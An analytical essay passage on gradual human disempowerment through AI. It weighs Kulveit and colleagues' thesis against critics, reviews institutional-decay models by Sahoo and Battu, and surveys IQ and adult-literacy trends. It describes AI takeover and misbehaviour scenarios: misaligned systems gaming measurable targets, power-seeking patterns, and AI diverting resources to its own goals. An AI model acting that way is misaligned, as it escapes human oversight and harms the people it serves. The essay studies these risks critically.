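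Governments also rely on people to use force for them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the groups it recruits from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove this restraint, and AI surveillance might let a government prevent protests. The law currently depends on human discretion too. If AI drafted and interpreted it, the law could become so complex that citizens would need AI to tell them what a ruling meant and whether they had grounds to challenge it.

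Governments would have strong reasons to make these changes anyway. Rival countries might otherwise gain a military or economic advantage from AI. AI administrators would also be fast and, provided the government could control them, wouldn't take bribes or resist orders out of conviction.

Citizens might welcome the early results, such as less crime and better public services. They would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. Reviewing the AI's work might require more AI. At the extreme, a state might see human involvement as slow or a security risk and deliberately remove it.

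The comparison with oil states is the most concrete support for this account, but it supports only part of it. Oil revenue can free a government from relying on taxpayers, but the government still needs human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work, and no such state has existed yet. The comparison also doesn't explain how the rulers themselves would lose power, only how citizens lose influence over them.

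### Why the checks might fail together

If the economy stopped serving people, voters could ask the government to step in. But institutions can also influence one another in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and cultural attitudes.

Some repairs would also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves an economic problem but makes citizens rely more on the government. Because the government no longer needs their taxes, it also has less reason to listen to them.

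Davidson asks why institutions that start out in reasonable shape wouldn't keep one another that way. One of the paper's authors replied that they could easily weaken one another instead. Feedback magnifies change in either direction, so the argument needs something to start the decline. Kulveit and colleagues point to the incentive to replace people with AI, which would affect companies, governments and culture at the same time. They don't estimate how strong this incentive would be compared with people's resistance.

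### Four dangers with different causes

A handover could go wrong in at least four ways, and a safeguard against one can make another worse.

A *misaligned system* pursues aims that differ from those of the people it serves, though it need not be hostile to them. It can do lasting harm only if it has enough authority to act on those aims and people miss the problem or fail to correct it. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. The ministry's system might reduce recorded hospitalisations by discouraging sick people from seeking care, and every monthly report would look like progress. Christiano also warned that training could produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden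 breakdowns.

*Concentrated power* requires a system that obeys, a small group that owns or instructs it, and nobody else able to resist. Aligning the system more closely with that group makes this danger worse. A president whose AI police never refuse an order can enforce orders that human officers might refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentration alone is not a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely also creates problems, because the AI may then be harder to monitor.

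*Values fixed at the time of the handover* can do harm even if nearly everyone shares them at first. This happens only if the system keeps pursuing them after people change their minds and people lack the power to update it. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of freedom and individuality would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. If one of those cultures had handed its government to a permanent, perfectly aligned system, its descendants might never have been able to live by that idea.

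*Loss of the means to take decisions back* requires only that people's alternatives to the system decay while they depend on it. The system may be well aligned, its owners may be benign, and it may work well for years. But once people can't take decisions back, a single bad update or a change in public values could leave them with a permanent problem.

Protecting against one of these dangers can therefore make the other worse. A bad minister can abuse the system if ministers can rewrite its aims at will, but if nobody can rewrite them, the values held at the time of the handover become permanent. A country would probably want something like a constitution, which a broad majority can amend but a single leader can't. That requires a working legislature and courts, so a country with weak institutions would find it harder to protect itself against both dangers.

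### Whether a benevolent system would still cost too much

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that even an AI that always acted in humanity's interests would be an existential threat. He defines autonomy as a person's capacity to direct their own life without external control, and assumes that no reward can compensate for losing it. He also assumes that AI will become smarter than people at many tasks, that people will outsource decisions until deciding for themselves becomes "illogical", and that institutions will then resist human decisions. People would have to either keep their freedom and accept worse outcomes or submit to AI.

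Krook illustrates this with self-driving cars. He cites an analysis in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. He then imagines a much more intelligent car whose only purpose is to prevent harm, which might refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. He compares life under such machines to a conservatorship, in which a judge lets a guardian make decisions for someone who can't make them well.

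His assumptions don't fit together well. If no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, refusing the machine's help is logical, however good its decisions are. His argument would work better as a prediction that people will give up their autonomy because deciding is tiring, even though they would be right to keep it. He is also mostly concerned with personal choices. No individual controls a country's epidemic response today, so in a handover each citizen would lose a small share of influence rather than control of her own life.

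The conservatorship comparison does show why reversibility matters. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship before a court ended it in 2021. A court can restore a person's rights because it stands outside the arrangement, but humanity as a whole would have no outside court.

### Who would actually lose power

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are cases of either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. He guesses that scenarios in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power are one-tenth as likely as either.

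His main reason is economic. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition among them might push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. People could also have aligned AI invest for them.

Kulveit replied that this makes the state more important, because the state has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Another defender of the paper added that a worker can recover from losing her savings by earning more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The defender also noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A critic answered that such barriers would keep AI systems out too, so the barriers would mainly enrich the humans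 who had access.

Davidson has the better argument here, because most of these mechanisms leave some humans very rich. One possible exception is an AI-run business that treats its own consumption as a business expense, so that its human owners never get to spend the money. Davidson agreed that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer. Even if he is right about capital, most people own too little of it to keep much influence.

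They also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture by choosing what to consume. Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces it can shape demand. Davidson replies that humans would still own the AI systems that produce it. A defender of the paper points out that human owners already produce clickbait for profit, so human ownership doesn't ensure culture is good for its audience.

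Davidson finds it hardest to see how people at the top would lose power. He thinks a few dozen people control the dominant governments and AI companies, and that with truthful AI advisers they would learn of the danger in time and could agree to avoid it. Kulveit answered that formal power often stops being real power. The British state, for example, does many things in the King's name that he doesn't decide. But a commenter objected that British monarchs didn't give up their power without a fight, since Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed. Their power also went to other people, so the monarchy is a poor precedent for humans losing power altogether.

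Another co-author gave a better answer, which is that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then pursues its own goals. His rivals would have to consider similar bargains to keep up. Davidson counts this as misalignment because the leader could have chosen an AI that represented his interests, but the co-author disagrees because the leader got what he asked for.

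The dispute is therefore partly about what "alignment" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if, roughly, it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agrees that a much stronger kind of alignment, with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, would prevent gradual disempowerment. But Davidson says that even if AI were aligned only in Kulveit's weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so the two also disagree about what would happen.

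Much of that disagreement is about whether good advice would be enough. One commenter accepted that truthful, aligned AI advisers might prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now. If leaders ignore good human advice because it is unwelcome, better advice from AI may not help.

### Whether people could wait and respond later

Davidson argues that because the process would be gradual, people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. He would therefore leave most of the work until then. He contrasts this with a sudden AI takeover or coup, where it may be too late to act once the danger is obvious.

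Waiting works only if the warning comes while people can still act on it. The ministry might see no sign of trouble until an unusual outbreak, years after its last epidemiologist left. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Waiting would be safer if someone were already tracking these measures.

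They are less confident about remedies than about the danger. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the greater the incentive to evade it. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power but keep part of what they produce for purposes of no value to people. Users prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and countries can't verify one another's systems well enough to make a deal. He found this "more convincing than I expected", though he still thought such an extreme outcome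 was unlikely.

### Whether bad government would give power to machines

Some defenders of the paper argue that the world is already badly run, with widespread corruption and failures to cooperate, and that AI will make this worse. A critic in the online discussion asked why this would transfer power to anything non-human. When a corrupt official steals public money, the money still goes to a person. A defender replied that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already hold power over people who have to deal with them. The critic's question still matters because weak institutions can explain why nobody stops a harmful trend, but not who or what would end up with the power.

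The defender's fuller answer was a thought experiment about two competing groups. One asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same thing on condition that humans stay in charge. If that condition puts the second group at any disadvantage, the first group wins, and its humans are no longer in power. The critic replied that an aligned AI could compete just as hard while leaving humans to decide how to use the resources in the end. The critic estimated that feeding everyone takes only about 1% of world GDP, so keeping people alive would cost little. Another commenter objected that a comfortable life costs far more than food.

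The outcome depends on whether keeping humans in charge has a one-off cost or a recurring one. Suppose the groups start out equal and the cautious group loses a fraction $c$ of its relative size each year. After $t$ years, its size relative to its rival is

$$(1-c)^t.$$

If caution shrank a group by 2% a year relative to its rival (an invented figure), the group would be 36% as large as the rival after 50 years. A single loss of 10% would leave it at 90% however long the competition lasted. The critic expects something closer to a single loss. The defender expects recurring losses, because checking whether systems are safe would continue to take substantial resources and some competitors would always be willing to skip it. Neither side has data on this, and a treaty or law that made all competitors bear the loss would change the result.

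### Dependence and permanent loss

In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people losing their agency for good, meaning their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Heavy dependence on AI does not yet meet that definition. On the gradual route, people transfer important decisions to AI, their effective influence erodes, and the realistic ways of restoring it then disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that every health ministry relied on AI would support the first step but would not settle whether people could still regain their influence.

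Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the influence people have now as separate from their chance of keeping or regaining it. A ministry that hands over every decision during an emergency may have almost no influence for six months, but an excellent chance of regaining it if its staff are only on leave. A ministry that still approves every order may have more influence today but a worse chance of keeping it if its experts are about to retire and nobody is training replacements.

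The distinction also affects how people estimate risk. Let $E$ be a permanent existential loss and $C$ a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c).$$

The last term is the probability of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, which includes gradual disempowerment. An estimate based only on catastrophes sets this term to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either term, so their analysis can't show how likely gradual disempowerment is.

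Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might come to rely on AI and lose influence, but their case that the loss would be permanent is weaker. It is harder to show that no later generation could regain that influence. Even if people failed to regain it for a long time, they might still do so later.

Sienicki and Sienicki also explain why an off switch might not be enough. To stop a harmful process, people have to notice it, find the parts responsible, and have the authority and technical means to interrupt them. They also need another way to keep essential services going.

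People can arrange such alternatives in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The ministry could run one outbreak exercise a year without its AI system to check, before a real emergency, whether its staff can still do the work.

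## Models in which weak institutions speed the handover

A ministry that makes bad decisions has more reason to delegate them to AI. Once it does, its officials get less practice, their posts start to look unnecessary, and experienced people leave. The remaining officials make worse decisions, so delegation looks even more sensible. If this loop is real, poor human decision-making makes a handover to AI more likely, whether or not it is necessary.

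*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes the general pattern, in which a threat damages the ability to respond to it. HIV destroys the immune system that would fight it, and a gang that bribes police officers becomes harder to prosecute. Responding requires the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, to carry out the plan, and to get others to cooperate. The imaginary health ministry could lose any of these if its epidemiologists left, hospitals ignored its orders or neighbouring countries stopped sharing case data. The essay places the point of no return well before total loss, so a ministry may still have staff and a budget but too little of either to recover.

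Delegation can look efficient for a long time because the work often improves. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where good decisions or documents keep arriving while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair them. One of his examples is a public office that automates triage (sorting cases by urgency) because its staff are overwhelmed. Applicants might get faster and more consistent answers, but years later one of them might ask why the rules treat her case as minor and find that no caseworker knows. Capacity dissolution differs from deskilling because it can happen even if a few specialists keep their skills. Yao's argument is conceptual. He explains how the loss could go unnoticed but not how often that happens.

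Nobody has tested the whole loop. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a version for individuals, who delegate mental tasks, lose practice and then delegate more. It cites evidence for the separate steps but states that no study has followed people through the complete cycle.

### Sahoo's model of institutional decay

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the loop to governments in a future where AGI already helps allocate public resources. AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most mental work. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting larger, less visible risks. Sahoo thinks people would gradually lose power mainly through this habit, which works by three mechanisms.

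The first is *salience capture*. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention promote whatever is sudden and upsetting, and institutions come under pressure to respond to it. Health officials might know that preparing for the next pandemic would save more lives than managing this week's scandal, and still move staff to the scandal. Human deliberation also looks slow compared with an algorithm that can respond at once.

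Repeated crises then cause a *capacity cascade*. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and takes analysts away from long-term work. Epidemiologists who never have time to finish a forecast leave for other jobs. Eventually the ministry can react to outbreaks, but its staff no longer know how to prevent them. Rebuilding that knowledge would take money also needed for the next crisis, and the AI system already seems to do the work more cheaply.

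*Value lock-in* follows. AI systems keep pursuing outdated values because institutions have lost the ability to revise the systems' goals.

Sahoo expresses the loop in two equations. In slightly simplified notation, human capacity $C$ changes from one year to the next according to

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and $U_t$ is 1 in a year when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The constants $\delta$ and $\alpha$ set how fast delegation and disuse erode capacity. The second equation closes the loop:

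$$D_t = f(S_t, 1/C_t).$$

In Sahoo's model, delegation rises as capacity falls and as $S_t$, the degree to which AI amplifies alarming news, increases. Sahoo argues that below a critical threshold of capacity, institutions would no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild.

In his simulation, capacity reaches that threshold in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Standard countermeasures, such as public registers for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

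### Where the dates come from

Sahoo assumed the two rates that drive these results and did not estimate them from institutions that use AI. He set $\delta$ at 8% a year, based largely on research on outsourcing, including a study of British prison privatisation. He set $\alpha$ at 9%, based on research on skill loss and organisational forgetting.

Some of the support for these figures is doubtful. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month without practice, he cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He also cites a reported loss of 10 to 15% a month to support an annual rate of 10 to 15%, although even 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year.

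The dates depend even more on the function $f$ and the value of the threshold, neither of which he specifies. If an institution delegated everything and never used its own capacity, his rates would shrink that capacity by 17% a year. It would fall by half in about four years, to a tenth in about twelve, and to a twentieth in about sixteen. Any of these levels could be the point of no return, so the equations don't produce a date until someone chooses a threshold.

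Sahoo also tried slower and faster rates, which put the threshold anywhere from 8 to 50 years away. Capacity reaches the threshold in every case, which he takes as a sign of robustness. But his first equation contains only losses, so if an institution keeps delegating at any steady rate, its capacity must eventually fall below any given level. Varying the rates therefore cannot test whether decline is inevitable. The equation also can't produce the recovery he shows for his full set of remedies, because nothing in it lets capacity grow.

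His one historical test uses US federal spending. By his count, spending on prevention and long-term capacity fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because $92 billion is 52% of only $177 billion and the federal government spends trillions. Even if the dollar figures are sound, they might show that crises draw money away from prevention, but they can't show whether delegating to AI makes this worse, because AI wasn't allocating the federal budget in those years.

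### Whether the decline came before AI

If those budget figures do reflect a decline, it began before governments had much AI to delegate to, so the loop may not start with AI. Schools, news media and governments may have been drifting from their purposes for decades as they pursued test results, audiences or the interests of a few. Models of gradual disempowerment mostly treat the loss of human capacity as damage that AI does. If some of that loss came first, AI would arrive in a society already less able to notice and correct problems, and dependence on AI could grow faster, go deeper and be harder to undo.

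On this account, the weaknesses reinforce one another. Schools affect how well people reason, the media affect what they reason about, and governments determine what they can do with their conclusions. Checking whether the decline has happened requires data on literacy, test scores and government responsiveness.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's systems satisfy human preferences fairly well. A sceptic can object that people's acceptance of a system is poor evidence that it satisfies their preferences, since they may dislike it but have no way to change it, or may have stopped imagining anything better. In a later paper, *Memetic Capture* (2026), Sahoo argues that cultural change is especially easy to miss because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. People know when they have lost a job to a machine, but may experience a shift in their tastes and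 values as simply changing their minds.

That could be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, since both contentment and complaint could then count as evidence of decline. Sahoo's proposed measurements avoid some of this problem because researchers could track them even if nobody felt a loss. They include what share of popular culture people create, what share of decisions about what to show audiences people make, and how much people interact with one another rather than with AI.

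The idea of an earlier decline also combines two faults. A government may be unable to carry out its decisions, or it may carry them out very well for the benefit of a small group. The second kind of government has the institutional capacity to buy and run AI systems competently. Its citizens would be in danger because it doesn't serve them, and a larger budget or better-trained officials might increase the danger.

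Existing models can allow for institutions that are weak from the start. Kulveit and colleagues already allow that some systems reward outcomes that are bad for people. Sahoo says that a society with low initial capacity will end up delegating everything, while one with high capacity can limit how much it delegates. *Disempowerment spirals* mentions in a footnote that humanity may never have been sufficiently in control, but doubts this, because there would probably still be an early stage at which people had the problem under control. The disagreement is therefore about where the process starts, which could change where it ends or only how long it takes.

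### When the starting point changes the outcome

Two toy models show the difference. They are illustrations with invented numbers, and $C$ again stands for capacity, from 0 to 1. In the first, capacity changes each year by

$$0.4\,C(1-C)(C-0.5).$$

The last factor creates a threshold at 0.5. Above it, capable institutions train successors and correct mistakes faster than they lose people. Below it, they lose people faster than they can replace them. In the second model, the yearly change is

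$$0.1\,(0.3-C),$$

which pulls every society towards 0.3, wherever it begins.

| Starting capacity | With a threshold, after 10 years | With a threshold, after 30 years | Without a threshold, after 10 years | Without a threshold, after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If there is a threshold, a modest difference at the start determines whether a society recovers or collapses. Otherwise, the weaker and stronger societies end up in nearly the same place, though the weaker one falls to 0.35 in about 7 years and the stronger one in about 17. People could use the extra ten years to improve AI safety or rebuild their institutions, but this would not change where the model ends. The claim that decline came before AI therefore matters most if a threshold exists.

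Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, works out when one would. His adaptive capacity, $z$, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z.$$

The variable $s$ measures how much people still explore for themselves by diagnosing problems and testing ideas. Exploring rebuilds capacity at a rate set by $\eta$, and routine work lets it decay at a rate set by $\rho$. AI that only supplies answers reduces $s$.

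A threshold appears only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1, meaning that capacity is easier to build when some already exists. This is plausible for a health ministry, where experienced epidemiologists train new ones and remember what went wrong last time. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, capacity regrows smoothly even from a low level.

With Battu's example values, which he doesn't present as estimates, the threshold without AI is about 0.05. When reliance on answer-giving AI reaches half its maximum, the threshold rises to about 0.29. A society with a capacity of 0.2 would recover in the first case and decline in the second, while one at 0.6 would keep most of its capacity in both. This is the clearest support for the view that an earlier decline could change the outcome. But once reliance passes about 58% of its maximum, the stable high level disappears and every society declines, so a strong start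 again only delays the decline.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar result with a model of average skill across a population. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and lose skill as they delegate. As long as AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, the model has two stable outcomes, one with full human skill and no delegation, and one with no skill and complete delegation. People's initial skill and delegation determine which they reach. As AI approaches the level of a fully skilled person, the outcome with full human skill stops being stable.

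The models differ on whether lost abilities can recover. In Battu's model, a society can keep declining after it gives up AI because too little capacity remains to rebuild from. Park and colleagues find that skill always grows back in their equations if people entirely stop delegating, but they expect the recovery to be so slow that the loss is irreversible in practice.

Neither model shows that real institutions have a threshold. Park and colleagues say current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the two stable outcomes or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Battu proposes a test in which researchers would bring randomly chosen teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, then give them unfamiliar problems. If only current AI use affected the results, his model would be unnecessary. If past use also mattered and retraining closed the gap, the results would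 support his account, though locating a threshold would take more evidence.

### Why weakness might slow delegation

All these models leave out the practical work of handing a decision to a machine. Roubini's argument about dysfunctional governments suggests that the places that most need help may be the least able to buy an AI system, run it or supply it with data.

A simple calculation shows how this could reverse the loop. Suppose an institution's wish to delegate is $1-C$, because weaker institutions want more help, and its means to delegate are $C$. If delegation requires both, it might be proportional to

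$$C(1-C).$$

Delegation is highest at a capacity of 0.5. It rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as an institution's capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then drops back to 0.16 as capacity falls to 0.2. The formula is invented, but it shows why "weak institutions delegate more" could be true of a depleted agency in a rich country and false of a ministry that can't keep its computers running.

A vendor could remove this obstacle. The company in the ministry's case offers to run the whole response and might bring its own engineers and data. The ministry would then need very little capacity to start delegating, but a good deal to monitor or replace the company.

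Unreliable technology can also keep people in practice. In Park and colleagues' simulation of highly capable AI, average human skill settled at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. A ministry with frequent power cuts may handle an epidemic worse this year but still have officials who know how to manage a response.

Distrust of government could also slow delegation to AI. People who think their government is corrupt or incompetent may expect it to choose a bad AI system, or to use a good one against them. They could resist government AI for the same reasons they resist other government programmes. Others might distrust officials so much that they prefer a machine. Only evidence about public attitudes can show which reaction is more common.

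Visible failure sometimes leads to reform. A badly handled outbreak could force a minister out and persuade voters to pay for more epidemiologists. Battu notes that low capacity might prompt an institution to protect training or to choose AI that makes its users think. Sahoo instead expects the money to go to emergency response, with little for prevention. Either could happen, but reform is more likely while people can still see the failure. If the ministry first installs a system that handles ordinary outbreaks well, Yao's account suggests that nobody will notice the lost expertise until something unusual happens. By then, there may be few people left who could lead the reform.

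### Remedies that need a working state

Sahoo's remedies deliberately make government less efficient. The constitution would protect prevention agencies' budgets by requiring a supermajority to change them, so that a crisis couldn't drain them. People would have to deliberate over high-impact decisions even when AI could decide faster, because unused abilities fade. Separate forums for regions and generations would keep debating what AI systems should aim for. Limits on capital flows and corporate political spending would stop trouble in one part of society from spreading to others. In his simulation, protected budgets alone delay the loss of capacity until about year 38, and all the remedies together prevent it.

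His own criticism of the standard countermeasures also applies to a constitutional budget and mandatory deliberation. He argues that a register of challenges is useless once nobody has the expertise or standing to bring one, and that the standard procedures fail just when people most need them. A constitutional budget similarly needs a supermajority to pass it and courts to enforce it. Mandatory deliberation needs officials who understand the decision, and a ministry with too few of them could hold every required meeting and still approve whatever the system proposed.

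*Memetic Capture* has the same problem. Sahoo wants permanent citizens' assemblies, chosen partly by lot, to set binding rules for AI that affects culture. He accepts that assemblies on an 18-month cycle would be too slow to review each product, so companies would need permission before releasing any new type of product. This plan requires a regulator strong enough to keep products off the market and a public that will obey an assembly's rules even when it dislikes them.

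The best reply is that a society should adopt these protections while it still can. That is good advice for countries with healthy institutions, but if the decline came before AI, some countries have already missed the chance and would need outside help or less demanding remedies. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do one task in five without AI raised average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. A ministry could adopt such a rule without amending a constitution, but it would still need a manager willing to enforce it when everyone was busy.

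Battu's example values suggest that a weak institution might first try reducing its reliance on AI. A ministry with a capacity of 0.1 that relied on AI at half the maximum level would be far below the threshold of 0.29, and a training programme that raised its capacity to 0.2 would not stop the decline. Reducing its reliance to below about 0.19 would lower the threshold below its existing capacity, so it could recover. The ministry might still need the system during an outbreak, but it could ask for one that makes officials give their own diagnosis before showing them an answer. In Battu's model, that would also lower the threshold, because people would do more of the exploration.

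## Measurements of decline in human cognition and institutions

If human capacity was already declining before AI arrived, tests of people's abilities and records of institutions' performance should show it. But average test scores can fall without any loss of ability, because a different group of people took the test or because an old test no longer suits the people taking it. Much of the research on cognitive decline consists of trying to rule out these explanations.

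### IQ scores that stopped rising

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In several countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. In a literature review, *The negative Flynn Effect*, Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn (2016) found nine studies that reported declines, in seven countries. They were looking for declines, so their count doesn't show how common declines are compared with gains.

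Norway has some of the best data, because its armed forces used to test nearly every young man. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) uses the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose through the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. Some researchers had suggested that scores were falling because less able parents were having more children. If that were the cause, scores would fall across families but not within them, because a younger brother doesn't get worse genes than an older one. The paper therefore compares the trend among brothers with the trend among first-born sons of different families.

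Bratsberg and Rogeberg's simpler comparison also showed a decline among brothers, but a much smaller one than across families. They then corrected for the tendency of a very high scorer's brothers to score closer to the average, for possible changes over time in the effect of being born later, and for the growing number of men without scores towards the end of the period. The men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than the raw averages suggested. After these corrections, the trend among brothers matched the trend across families, and *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) attributes both the rise and the fall to environmental causes. The match depends on the corrections, but there was some decline among brothers even without them, and neither genes nor a changing mix of families explains that decline. Bratsberg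 and Rogeberg don't know which environmental causes were responsible.

Comparing brothers can't show whether the test still measures the same thing, since both brothers took it. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, looked separately at the test's three parts, figure puzzles, word meanings and arithmetic. Scores rose until 1993, when the men born in 1975 turned 18, and most of that rise came from the puzzles. The later fall came mainly from words and arithmetic. Nordmo and colleagues also modelled general mental ability, the common factor that makes people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others, and concluded that it did not account for the fall.

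Scores may have fallen because some of the words in the test have gone out of use since the 1950s, or because people who carry calculators practise less arithmetic. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) mention both explanations in their review, *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. Outdated words would be a fault in the test, whereas weaker arithmetic is a real loss, though a narrow one. They also warn that finding faults in a test doesn't rule out a genuine decline in ability. It is hard to tell from more recent Norwegian scores whether ability has declined, because the armed forces no longer test everyone. Since 2010, young people have first filled in a health questionnaire, and only some are then called in for testing (Fadum, Borud and Strand, 2018, *The Norwegian Armed Forces Health Registry and use of military screening data*).

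In Denmark, a change in the test accounts for much of the apparent fall. Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, used records of about 1.56 million men born between 1940 and 2000. They set the average for men born in 1940 at 100 and estimated that it rose to 108.9 for those born in 1980, then fell by 0.6 points over the births of the 1980s and 1.3 over those of the 1990s. But one point of that 1.3-point fall came between the men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, when the army switched from a paper booklet to a computer between the two groups. Scores were flat after that. The peak is also uncertain, because the researchers lacked complete scores for men born between 1959 and 1986 and filled the gap with a fitted curve.

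Changes in who took the test push the other way. Denmark excuses some men on health grounds before they reach the test, and the share it excuses rose from 13% of those born in 1987 to about 20% of the youngest. Let $T$ be the average among men who took the test, $e$ the share who were excused, and $d$ the number of points by which excused men would have scored lower. The average for all men is then

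$$M = T - e\,d.$$

If $d$ were 10 (an invented figure), a flat average among the tested men would hide a real fall of 0.7 points among all men, nearly as large as the drop when the computers were introduced.

Even taken at face value, the Danish decline is small. Men born in 2000 still score about 107, roughly the same as men born in the mid-1960s, who are now old enough to run government ministries.

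Other countries have seen gains. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose in every ability between 2005 and 2018, most of all in reasoning with numbers, which is close to one of the skills that fell in Norway. The 2005 sample didn't match the population by age and sex, so the comparison between 2011 and 2018 is more reliable. The paper also cites a reported fall in IQ in France between 1999 and 2009, which a later analysis traced to test questions that worked differently for the two groups.

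In the United States, *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) found mixed results. Scores for verbal reasoning, visual puzzles, and letter and number series dropped between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating objects generally rose from 2011, according to Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023). This evidence is weaker than the conscript data because people who take a test online are not a cross-section of the country, and the kind of person who does so may have changed a lot in twelve years.

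### Adults who struggle to read

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an adult skills survey called PIAAC, which tests skills closer to those that citizens and officials use every day. Interviewers visit a random sample of adults at home and give them practical reading and arithmetic problems. The survey sorts the results into levels. People at Level 1 can usually find a single fact in a short text but struggle with anything longer or less direct.

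US results got much worse between 2017 and 2023, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), published by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs the survey in the US.

| US adults aged 16–65 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average literacy score | 271 | 258 |
| Literacy at Level 1 or below | 19% | 28% |
| Literacy at Level 3 or above | 48% | 44% |
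| Average numeracy score | 255 | 249 |
| Numeracy at Level 1 or below | 29% | 34% |

The share in the middle of the literacy scale fell from 33% to 28%. Peggy Carr, then the NCES commissioner, called this a "dwindling middle". However, the share of Americans at the top level of numeracy has risen over the past decade. A health ministry recruits its epidemiologists from near the top of these scales, so a growing number of poor readers might not affect its forecasts, but could make them harder to explain to the public.

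Immigration alone can't account for the rise in the share of US adults with low literacy, though it could contribute because the survey tests reading in English. University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) finds that this share rose from 18% in 2012 to 27% in 2023, while the mix of native-born and foreign-born people among low scorers stayed about the same. The number of native-born low scorers must therefore also have grown by about half relative to the adult population.

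The survey also changed. In earlier rounds people could answer on paper or a laptop, but the Institute of Education Sciences (2022), the parent body of NCES, announced that the new round would use only tablets. According to NCES's *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*, the designers also revised the definition of literacy to give more weight to online reading, and some tasks now require people to compare several sources. They tried to keep the scores comparable with the old ones, but someone who reads a letter well might still do badly with a web page on an unfamiliar device.

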